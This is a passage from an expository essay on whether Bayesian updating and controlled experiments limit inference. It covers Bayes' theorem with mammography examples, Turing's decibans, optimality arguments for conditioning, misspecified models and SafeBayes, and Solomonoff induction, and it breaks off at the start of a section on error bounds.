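# Whether Bayesian updating and experiment limit what any reasoner can infer

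## The question, Bayes' theorem and the controlled experiment

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence. A reasoner who follows it gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the new evidence well and lowers the probability of those that predicted it badly. The size of each change is calculated with Bayes' theorem, named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the doctrine of chances appeared in the 1760s, after his death. A controlled experiment is a way of obtaining evidence. The experimenter changes one thing on purpose, keeps the rest the same as far as possible, and compares the outcomes.

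People often call Bayesian updating the best possible way to learn from evidence, and controlled experiment the only sure way to learn about causes. If both claims held without qualification, no person, research community or computer program could infer more from a set of data than Bayes' theorem yields, or learn what causes what faster than experiments allow. It is hard to tell how far these limits hold, because the two claims mix mathematics with assumptions about the world and with habits that scientists developed to guard against their own mistakes.

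### Bayes' theorem

Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior*, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis after the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

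The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, summed over the cases where the hypothesis is true and where it is false: P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H). To prove the theorem, note that the probability that H and E both hold equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H), then set these products equal and divide by P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the result a "mathematical triviality" but says it is of great value because likelihoods are typically easier to determine than posteriors and less a matter of opinion.

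Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, supposes a region where 1% of women have breast cancer. Mammography detects 90% of the cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9% of the women without cancer. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator adds the false positives, 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891, for a total of 0.0981. The probability is therefore about 9.2%.

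Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists this question at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered 80% to 90%, and another 19% answered 1%. The higher answer is close to the test's detection rate, which is a likelihood and not a posterior. The lower answer is the prior, unchanged by the test result.

Many people find the theorem easier to use with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

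posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its denial does. In the screening case the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which is again 9.2%. This form separates the prior odds from the strength of the evidence, which people confuse. A doctor who had already felt a lump might start from a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the test performs equally well on such patients, a positive result has the same likelihood ratio of 10, but the posterior odds are 10 to 4, or 71%.

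Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a reasoner holds at a single moment. Bayesian updating, also called *conditioning*, is a further rule about how those probabilities should change over time. It says that when a reasoner learns E and nothing else, the new probability of H should equal the old P(H | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. A person can accept the theorem, as everyone does, and still ask why anyone should follow the rule, since the proofs that the rule is optimal need additional premises.

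### Bits of evidence

Reasoners usually have many pieces of evidence, and multiplying long chains of ratios is tedious. Alan Turing met this problem as a wartime codebreaker. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which the British government declassified decades after the war, Turing (2015) replaced the ratios with their logarithms so that he could add instead of multiply. His unit was the deciban, evidence that multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the tenth root of ten, or about 1.26. The more common unit today is the *bit of evidence*, which doubles the odds and equals about three decibans.

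On this scale, the positive mammogram, with its likelihood ratio of 10, provides 3.3 bits of evidence. Adding this to the prior odds of 1 to 99, or −6.6 bits, gives −3.3 bits, so cancer is still unlikely. *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a reasoner who starts at even odds and makes five independent observations of one bit each. Each observation doubles the odds, though the probability rises by less each time, from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Certainty lies infinitely far along the scale in both directions, so if a reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

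Scores for separate pieces of evidence can be added only if the pieces are independent once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. Turing illustrated the addition with a man who died in his bed, whose father had died of heart failure, and who slept on the ground floor. Using invented statistics, he gave these facts scores of 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans in favour of heart failure as the cause of death. Added to a prior of −6 decibans (odds of 1:4), they brought the odds to about 16:1. But if sleeping on the ground floor made a man likelier to die in bed, adding both scores would count some of the evidence twice. The same condition applies to a second mammogram. An independent second positive would raise the odds from 10:99 to 100:99, slightly better than even. If some peculiarity of the woman's tissue caused the first false alarm, however, it may well cause another, and the second result then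 adds little.

### The controlled experiment

Suppose a gardener wants to know whether a fertiliser makes tomato plants grow taller. She could look at the plants of neighbours who use it. If they are tall, the fertiliser may work, or keen gardeners may both buy fertiliser and water more often. Both hypotheses predict tall plants, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. She therefore gains close to zero bits of evidence from each garden about which hypothesis is true, however many gardens she visits.

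So she sets up forty pots with the same soil, light and water. She draws lots to pick twenty for the fertiliser and leaves the other twenty without it. This is a *controlled experiment*, a study that sets one factor and holds the others fixed or balances them by chance. From the untreated pots, the control group, she learns how tall the plants would have grown anyway, which she could never learn from the treated pots alone. Keeping the soil, light and water equal removes the differences she has thought of. There may be others she cannot fix or has not thought of, such as the vigour of individual seeds, and drawing lots makes them unlikely to pile up in one group. Setting the fertiliser herself, instead of recording who happens to use it, is an *intervention*.

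If the fertiliser works, she should now expect a large difference in height between the groups, which would be surprising if it did nothing and the groups differed only by luck. The experiment has turned a likelihood ratio near 1 into one that can be very large, and Bayes' theorem applies to the result as it would to any other evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists often design experiments so that people who disagree about the hypothesis can agree about the likelihoods. Any dispute that remains after the result is then about priors.

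Controlling an experiment in physics often means shielding it from outside disturbances. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational pull between metal balls in a laboratory. Cavendish used a torsion balance (a hanging rod that a tiny sideways force can twist), a ball of about 160 kilograms, and an enclosure around the whole apparatus to keep out wind and vibration. The measurement required a deliberate setup like this because ordinary disturbances swamp the effect. By titotal's figures, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the gravitational force of another apple half a metre away.

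### Three senses of "limit"

When someone claims that Bayesian updating or experiment limits what a reasoner can infer, the claim may have any of three quite different standings.

The limit may be a theorem that applies to every reasoner. For example, a single binary digit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability (Yudkowsky, 2008, *That Alien Message*). A binary digit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question, not a bit of evidence; the positive mammogram was one binary digit and 3.3 bits of evidence. The claim is easy to show, at least when every hypothesis predicts a definite answer. Let the hypotheses that predict "yes" have total probability p. A "yes" comes with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a "no" comes with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A lucky answer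 can eliminate far more, but no reasoner with consistent probabilities can count on one, however intelligent.

Other limits hold under stated assumptions. Turing considered a case in which three intercepted messages all had V as their seventeenth letter and G as their eighteenth, and asked whether a rule of the cipher put them there. He guessed the prior probability of such a rule at 1 in 5,000,000. If the letters were random, one message would have that pair with probability 1/676, and all three would have it with probability 1/676³. The evidence therefore multiplied the odds of a rule by about 309 million, to roughly 60 to 1 in favour. Turing warned that the argument was "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. The fixed pair might change from day to day, for instance, or VG might stand for a common pair such as TH.

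Turing's arithmetic was sound, but the figure of 60 to 1 depends on his *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses to which a reasoner gives some probability. If that set does not contain the truth, the reasoner has a *misspecified model*. Conditioning will then keep shifting probability among wrong answers, and nothing in the formula will show that the right one is missing.

People adopted some other rules because of their own weaknesses. Gigerenzer's remedy for the doctors was to replace percentages with counts. Ten women in every 1,000 have cancer, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 others also test positive, so only nine of the 98 women who test positive have cancer. After one session, 87% of the gynaecologists could do such calculations. As Gigerenzer points out, the choice of format makes no difference to a computer program. Converting percentages into counts is good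 advice for people, but the rule does not limit reasoning in general. Laboratories have similar rules. The gardener might ask a friend who does not know which pots got the fertiliser to measure the plants, in case her own hopes bias her readings. An automatic measuring device would make that precaution unnecessary.

The demand for controlled experiments falls under more than one of these headings. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything a reasoner could see without intervening, it follows mathematically that more looking will never separate them. Whether a particular pair of hypotheses is in that position depends on assumptions about what other factors might be involved. Some experimental procedures, like using the friend with the tape measure, exist because experimenters are human.

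### Ideal and bounded reasoners

Theorems about Bayesian updating usually describe an *ideal reasoner*, which has unlimited computing power and conditions without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of requirements for such a reasoner includes probabilities precise to any number of digits and *logical omniscience*, which means giving probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. Every actual person and machine is a *bounded reasoner*, with limited time and computing power.

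Turing's codebreaking shows how wide the gap can be between what the evidence implies and what a reasoner can calculate. Turing observed that, given all the intercepted messages, the theoretical answer is nearly always that one key has a probability almost indistinguishable from 1 and the rest are virtually impossible. But "a direct attempt to determine these probabilities would obviously not be ...", so the codebreakers had to work with selected parts of the evidence whose probabilities they could calculate.

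In 1915, Einstein similarly became more confident in general relativity without gaining new data. He worked out that the theory entailed a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. An ideal reasoner with the theory already in its hypothesis space would have known this consequence without having to work it out.

If even an ideal reasoner could not infer some fact from a body of data, then no bounded reasoner with the same data and prior assumptions can reliably infer it. But a bounded reasoner's failure does not show that an ideal reasoner would also fail. People may study data for years and find nothing because the data contain too little information, or because they missed what the data support.

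### Three positions

Almost everyone in this debate accepts Bayes' theorem, but they disagree about how close human practice already comes to the limits on inference and how much of learning the theorem describes.

Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, accepts in *That Alien Message* that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much. He holds that this limit is far above anything human science has achieved and therefore gives little reason to expect a much more capable reasoner to need as much data as people do.

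titotal, who wrote in reply to a passage of that essay about what a superintelligence could infer from a few video frames of a falling apple, holds that deductions require observations "fit for purpose". On this view no amount of intelligence can make up for the wrong scale, the wrong instrument or a variable that nobody has isolated, although a better reasoner could get through the same experiments' results much faster.

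Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, including the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, hold that knowledge grows when people conjecture explanations and criticise them, and that adjusting the probabilities of theories plays no part. Deutsch told Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that Bayes' theorem is true but the theory of knowledge people have built on it is a mistake. In *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, he argues that science seeks explanatory power instead of high probability.

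## What the optimality theorems for Bayesian updating prove

The claim that conditioning is the best possible way to learn usually rests on one of four arguments, which start from betting prices, accuracy, average losses, and the logic of "and" and "not". These arguments reach different conclusions, though all of them are said to show that conditioning is "optimal".

### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The philosopher David Lewis devised one against people who plan to update by some rule other than conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

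The screening test shows how it works. A doctor gives her patient a 1% probability of cancer and a 9.81% probability of a positive result, so her probability of cancer given a positive result is 9.17%. But she plans to jump to 50% if the result is positive. A bookmaker who knows this offers her two deals before the test, both fair by her own probabilities:

- She sells, for $91.74, a ticket that pays its holder $1,000 if the patient has cancer. If the test is negative, the sale is off and she returns the money.
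- She buys, for $40.05, a ticket that pays her $408.26 if the test is positive.

If the result is negative, the sale is cancelled, the second ticket is worthless, and she has lost $40.05. If the result is positive, she collects $408.26. She now considers $500 a fair price for the cancer ticket, so the bookmaker sells it back to her for that amount. In total she has received $500 ($91.74 plus $408.26) and paid $540.05, so she has again lost $40.05, whether or not the patient has cancer.

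The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a general recipe for bets in which a reasoner's sure loss equals the gap between her planned probability and her conditional probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. The loss is zero only when she plans to condition. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no such betting strategy works against someone who updates by conditioning.

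The argument assumes that a person's probabilities determine the prices she considers fair, that she will accept any combination of fair bets, and that she has settled on her updating rule in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument fails without the last assumption. If the doctor has no plan and finds herself at 50% after the result, the bookmaker cannot know beforehand which deals to offer, so no strategy guarantees him a profit. The argument therefore counts against planning to break the rule, but not against every unplanned change of mind.

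She could also refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only illustrate a conflict in her opinions, since her present probabilities and her plan imply different prices for the same ticket.

### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, dropped the bets and asked which updating rule a reasoner should expect to leave her with the most accurate probabilities. That requires a measure of accuracy. A common one is squared error: if the doctor reports probability q, her error is (1 − q)² when the patient has cancer and q² when she does not. If p is the probability of cancer given the positive result, the expected error is

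p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. With p at 9.2%, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Report after a positive test | Error if cancer | Error if no cancer | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.090 |
| 9.2% | 0.825 | 0.008 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.737 |

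By this measure, the gynaecologists who kept the prior of 1% as their answer did almost as well as they would have with the correct calculation, while those who answered about 90% did far worse.

If the doctor measured plain distance from the truth instead of its square, reporting 0% would give an expected error of 0.092 and reporting her actual probability would give 0.167, so she would expect a smaller error if she misreported. The theorem excludes such measures by requiring a *strictly proper* score, under which a reasoner always expects to do better by reporting her actual probabilities than by reporting any others. Squared error qualifies, and so does the logarithmic score, which penalises a reasoner by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

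Greaves and Wallace's theorem compares plans, each of which specifies the probabilities the reasoner will adopt after each thing they might learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), if the score is strictly proper, a plan maximises expected accuracy by the reasoner's prior if and only if it is a plan to condition. In the mammogram example, planning to condition on whichever result comes back gives an expected squared error of 0.0092, against 0.0099 for ignoring the test. The gain is small because few women in the population have cancer.

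Peter Brown showed in 1976 that a reasoner who will face a practical decision after seeing the evidence should expect conditioning to serve that decision best. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) presents this argument alongside the one about accuracy. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later strengthened the accuracy result with a proof that does not rely on expectations. They added the accuracy of the prior to the accuracy of the plan, and showed that anyone who does not plan to condition could have had a different prior and plan with a better total in every possible state of the world.

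The theorem also assumes that the reasoner is certain that whatever she learns will be true, and that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that a rational person can easily fail to meet these conditions. When they fail, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to respond to learning P by conditioning on the fact that one learned P, instead of on P itself.

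The Monty Hall puzzle illustrates the difference. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it, opens door 3. If the contestant conditions only on "there is a goat behind door 3", the probability that the car is behind door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If she conditions on "the host showed me the goat behind door 3", it stays at 1/3, which is correct if the host chooses at random when both other doors hide goats. The theorem requires a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, which the host's two possible actions form but "goat behind door 2" and "goat behind door 3" do not, because both can be true.

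This is more a warning about what to condition on than an objection to conditioning. A more basic disagreement is about expectation itself. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow found that if a reasoner may give extra weight to bad outcomes, as some decision theorists allow, the argument about plans leads to a different updating rule.

### Rules that no other rule beats

The statistician Abraham Wald proved his *complete class theorem* in the 1940s without assuming that anyone has a prior. He judged a rule by its *risk* under each hypothesis, which is its average loss if that hypothesis is true. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher under any hypothesis and lower under at least one.

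A doctor who reports a 50% chance of cancer after every mammogram, positive or negative, has a squared error of 0.25 for every patient. A colleague who updates by Bayes' rule from a prior of 50% reports 91% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. His average squared error is 0.089 for patients with cancer and 0.083 for patients without it. Because his error is lower on average in both groups, it would be lower on average in any population, even one where only 1% of women have cancer and his prior is badly wrong.

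Wald showed that, given finitely many hypotheses and some mild conditions on the losses, any rule that does not match conditioning from any prior is dominated by one that does. We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks under the various hypotheses. A reasoner can toss a coin to choose between two rules, so the points fill a region without dents. The undominated rules lie on its lower edge. At each of them, a straight line (or a plane, if there are more than two hypotheses) touches the region without cutting it, and its slope gives the weights on the hypotheses that form the prior. When there are infinitely many hypotheses, the result must be modified because some undominated rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. One example is the average of a set of measurements whose errors follow a bell curve.

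Wald's theorem is attractive because it starts from how well rules perform instead of from what people believe, but it does little to help anyone choose a prior. A doctor who reports a 0% chance of disease for every woman makes no error on healthy women, and any rule that sometimes reports more than 0% does worse on them. No rule therefore dominates hers, even though it is the rule one gets by conditioning from a prior of zero.

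### Plausibility and logic

The physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that mentions neither bets nor losses. He asked what numbers could represent degrees of plausibility, and assumed, roughly, the following:

- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
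- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

One can combine the parts of "A and B and C" by starting with A and B or with B and C, and both orders must give the same number. If the combining function is also reasonably smooth, it must amount to multiplication after a change of scale. On the new scale, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The assumption about "not" then gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and Bayes' theorem follows.

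In 1999, Joseph Halpern constructed a finite set of statements whose plausibilities satisfy conditions like Cox's but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Rigorous versions of the theorem, such as the one Jeff Paris gave in 1994, rule out such cases by assuming enough statements that their plausibilities fall in every interval, however small. Defenders reply that a general method of reasoning should handle any statement someone might add, including the results of long series of coin tosses, which would supply the missing values. This reply seems fair for an ideal reasoner, but it is less clear why it should bind one who considers only a handful of hypotheses.

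The requirement of a single number is more contentious. Someone who has never thought about whether a distant moon has an ocean may have no exact probability for it, but Cox assumed without argument that she has one. His result also covers only the plausibilities a reasoner holds at one time. Conditioning requires the further assumption that, after learning E, she should find each claim as plausible as she previously found it given E.

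### By the reasoner's own probabilities

The accuracy theorem applies to a reasoner who already has a prior and likelihoods. If her evidence meets the theorem's conditions, no other updating rule has higher expected accuracy than Bayesian updating, when she calculates the expectation with her own prior and likelihoods. Greater intelligence does not remove this limit, but people often take the theorem to prove much more.

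The theorems don't establish which estimate will have the smaller error in a particular case. If a woman who tests positive does have cancer, the doctor who reported 50% has an error of 0.25 and the one who reported 9.2% has an error of 0.825. By the second doctor's own calculation, this will happen for about one in eleven women who test positive.

The theorems also don't imply that the prior or the likelihoods are accurate. Suppose the patient belongs to a group in which a doctor has already felt a lump, so the prior should have been 20% and the probability after a positive result 71%. A doctor who starts from 1% and updates correctly still reports 9.2%. Calculated with the better prior, her expected squared error is 0.59, compared with 0.25 for a colleague who just guesses 50%.

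The theorems also compare rules without considering whether a reasoner can carry them out. A reasoner who cannot calculate the posterior must choose among approximations, and the proof that the exact posterior is best does not show which approximation comes closest.

### When every hypothesis is false

Although the problems caused by a poor prior often fade as evidence accumulates, Jewson (2026) points out in a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that those caused by a misspecified model generally do not.

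Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 50% of the time or 90% of the time, with even prior odds. Each toss supplies on average 0.42 bits of evidence for 50% over 90%. After a hundred tosses she can expect about 42 bits, or odds of about four trillion to one in favor of the coin being fair, even though it is biased and she has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

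She has at least moved to the better of her two hypotheses. More generally, under suitable conditions, the posterior gathers around the hypothesis closest to the truth. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits per observation by which the data favour the truth over the hypothesis. But her stated uncertainty will still be wrong. According to Jewson, the posterior settles into a bell curve around the closest value, but its width no longer matches how much estimates would vary from one sample to another. Her 95% interval may therefore miss even that closest value more than 5% of the time.

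Many statisticians were reassured by the idea that conditioning finds the closest hypothesis available. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; journal version 2017) tested that idea with simulated data.

Grünwald and van Ommen generated an outcome that depended on four input variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus random noise. The Bayesian program was not told how many inputs mattered, so its prior covered linear models with anywhere from zero to 50 inputs, or up to 100 in some runs. All of these models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was true in the control runs. In the other runs, each data point had a 50% chance of having every input and the outcome set to exactly zero. Otherwise, they generated the point as before, but with twice the noise variance, so that the overall variance stayed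 the same. The model with the right four coefficients was then wrong only in its assumption about the noise, and it still gave the best predictions available.

Conditioning performed excellently when the assumption was true. When it was false, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs, predicted new outcomes badly, and understated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and recovery took longer when the program considered up to 100 inputs instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover if the number of inputs had no upper limit. They did not prove this for linear models, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar failure in a more artificial problem.

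The extra points do this damage, even though they lie exactly on the correct line, because Bayesian predictions average over hypotheses, and the average can differ from every hypothesis in the space. The overcomplicated models nearly agree where all the inputs are zero and scatter elsewhere, so their average approximates the uneven noise that no single model can express. This mixture gives the data a higher probability than the best single model does, so conditioning favors it even though its predictions have a larger squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore see nothing wrong with conditioning for a reasoner who cares only about the logarithmic score.

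Grünwald and van Ommen describe the experiment as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same failure. Several standard non-Bayesian methods, including the usual form of cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. The simulations show that uneven noise can be enough to cause the failure in one of the most common models in statistics.

### Counting the evidence for less

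Their repair was to weaken the evidence. They raised the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and at η = 0 the reasoner learns nothing. A value of about 0.4 worked in one of their illustrations. At η = 0.4, each bit of evidence counts as 0.4 bits, so a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.5 instead of 10.

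Putting a prior on the learning rate η and updating it by Bayes' theorem tends to give values near 1 and does not improve the predictions. SafeBayes instead goes through the data in order, predicts each point from the earlier ones at various learning rates, and keeps the rate with the smallest total loss. It computes the loss for single hypotheses drawn from the posterior, so a mixture gets no credit for predicting better than its members. SafeBayes did slightly worse than conditioning when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy with the wrong model as with the correct one, which is expected when half the points carry almost no information.

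The learning rate belongs to a wider family of methods called *generalised Bayesian updating*. Jewson explains these through a result that Pier Giovanni Bissiri and colleagues published in 2016. The ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises the sum of its average loss on the data, measured by the logarithmic score, and its divergence from the prior. This description doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. It also allows a reasoner to replace the logarithmic score with another loss. This is often worth doing because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a single outlier can pull the whole posterior towards it.

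Jewson calls this a new and fast-moving field. In work he reviews, Davide Agnoletto and colleagues showed in 2025 that a regression analysis that assumes only how the mean and variance behave, instead of a complete probability distribution, leads to a posterior with a learning rate. Other papers from that year gave a stronger justification for losses that resist outliers, or applied the same trade-off to predictions instead of parameters. These methods require someone to calibrate the scale of the loss, because multiplying it by ten makes the posterior much narrower without changing the best-fitting value. A single learning rate cannot in general give the right width for every parameter at once. If the original model was correct, many of these methods also use the data less efficiently than conditioning would.

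This is all consistent with Greaves and Wallace's result. A reasoner who is certain that the noise is even will expect conditioning to do best, and she is right by her own probabilities. She would use a smaller learning rate only if she suspected that her likelihoods were wrong and had no better ones to replace them.

### Checking the model

In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, the statistician Andrew Gelman restates his longer argument with Cosma Shalizi that successful Bayesian statistics follows "sophisticated forms of hypothetico-deductivism", in which scientists propose a model, derive its consequences and try to refute it.

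On this account, conditioning happens inside a model. Afterwards the statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets and compares them with the real one. The reasoner with the biased coin could do this after seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. Her posterior puts almost all its probability on the coin being fair. A fair coin gives 500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so practically none of her simulations would contain as many as 600. She would conclude that something is wrong with both hypotheses. She could not have learned this by conditioning, because the probabilities of her hypotheses sum to one both before and after the evidence. Similarly, anyone who plotted Grünwald and van Ommen's data would have noticed that half the points were at the origin.

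A commenter named Olav objected that Gelman uses a distribution as a practical device for handling uncertainty, while most philosophers want a theory of rational belief. Gelman replied that he does not think it makes sense, even in philosophy, to speak of the probability that a hypothesis is true, although he granted that doing so can be useful in many settings.

Bayesians usually reply that a check of this kind is informal updating over a larger hypothesis space. Any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable if the coin is fair. The 600 heads are alarming only because we can easily think of a hypothesis that makes them much less surprising, namely that the coin has a 60% bias toward heads. A reasoner who had given that hypothesis some probability at the start would have reached it by conditioning. Solomonoff induction extends this reply to its limit by giving some prior weight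 to every computable hypothesis.

The reply works for an ideal reasoner, but for anyone else it only describes what she would have done if she had thought of more hypotheses. She can reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of", but 600 heads has no definite likelihood under that description, so she cannot use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much to raise its probability. In practice, Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right that noticing a bad model is a separate skill from conditioning, and that a reasoner can condition perfectly without it.

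### Sets of probabilities

Another response is to drop Cox's assumption that a single number measures plausibility. With *imprecise probabilities*, a reasoner holds a set of priors and conditions each one on the evidence. A doctor who can say only that the probability of cancer is between 1% and 20% would conclude after a positive mammogram that it is between 9.2% and 71%.

A range reflects what she knows more accurately, but it is less useful. If a biopsy is worthwhile only if the probability of cancer is above 30%, the range does not settle the decision, and she needs a further rule, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. Evidence can also widen the range, as it does here. If she starts with every prior strictly between 0 and 1, no number of mammograms will narrow it, because for any set of results, some prior is extreme enough to offset them.

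Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a related theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, in a series of essays that began in 2020. It is a theory of learning designed for an agent whose environment is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe in full. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before, and leave the other digits open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set. If the agent can learn the class of hypotheses, and the true environment fits one of them, then in the long run it does about as well as the worst case for that hypothesis guarantees, however complicated the environment is in other respects.

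Updating has to change as well. If the agent simply conditioned each distribution in the set, the evidence could change which one is the worst case, and the agent would abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by recording the utility the agent expected in the outcomes that did not occur. Two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence may therefore update differently if their goals differ. The guarantee is only a lower bound, which can be well below what an agent with a complete and correct model would achieve.

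## Prior probabilities and universal induction

If a reasoner's hypothesis space contains the truth, conditioning will usually lead her to it, but how long that takes depends on her prior. Ann and Ben each consider two hypotheses about the earlier coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. One is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it has exactly this bias. Ann gives the bias a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and Ben gives it 1 in a billion. After 500 tosses, 300 of them heads, both have received 14.5 bits of evidence for the bias. Ann started 10 bits against it and now gives odds of about 24 to 1 that the coin is biased. Ben started 30 bits against it and still gives odds of about 42,000 to 1 that the coin is fair. Both have updated correctly. At this rate, Ann passed even odds after about 340 tosses, and Ben will reach them after about 1,030.

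Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, bounds how much a poor prior can worsen a Bayesian's predictions, for any list of hypotheses and any data. She averages her hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Each prediction's loss is measured with the logarithmic score in bits, so giving 50% to what happens adds a loss of one bit. Her total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on her list by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the prior she gave that hypothesis. This holds because the probability she gives to the whole sequence of data is the sum, over all her hypotheses, of each one's prior times the probability it gives the data, and this sum is at least as large as any single term.

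Ann will therefore lose at most about 10 bits more than someone who knew the bias from the start, and Ben at most about 30, however long they toss. It also follows, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows, that the total expected error is finite when one of the hypotheses is true, so the predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

### Programs as hypotheses

A hypothesis with zero prior probability can never gain any, so it seems safest for a prior to leave out as few hypotheses as possible. No prior can include them all. A prior can give positive probability only to as many hypotheses as fit on a list, and no list, even an infinite one, can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, because there are uncountably many. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of every hypothesis that a computer could calculate. The method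 he built on it is called *Solomonoff induction*.

Solomonoff treated every problem of inference as the task of predicting the next symbol in a long sequence. A weather record, for instance, becomes a string of binary digits, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. The prediction then works as follows:

- Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Each program that prints a sequence of digits is a hypothesis about the data.
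- Give each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by accident if one tosses a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.
- As the data arrive, strike out every program whose output disagrees with them.
- Add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 1 next, and divide by the total weight of those that print either digit. The result is the probability of a 1.

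Suppose the data so far are 0101 and, to keep the sums small, the machine has only these five programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Next digit after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 1/8 | Fails at the second digit |
| Repeat 011 | 6 | 1/64 | Fails at the third digit |
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 0 forever | 9 | 1/512 | 0 |
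| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 9 | 1/512 | 1 |

The surviving weights are 16/512, 1/512 and 1/512, so the next digit is 0 with probability 17/18, or about 94%. The real calculation covers infinitely many programs.

Nobody can predict every digit in a record of coin tosses or weather, so the method also needs hypotheses that give probabilities. Such a hypothesis can be a program that, for example, assigns a 60% chance to a 1 at every step. According to Sterkenburg, a weighted average over all such programs produces the same class of predictors as the coin-tossing construction.

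The list of programs also contains other people's methods of prediction. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* gives the example of an exact copy of the reader, who is trying to guess the next digit in the same sequence. If a computer could imitate the reader, that copy is one of the programs, with a very low weight because it is complex. The bound on losses applies to this program as it does to any other hypothesis.

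### The bound on errors

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. This is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the process that generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares is finite, even for an endless sequence:

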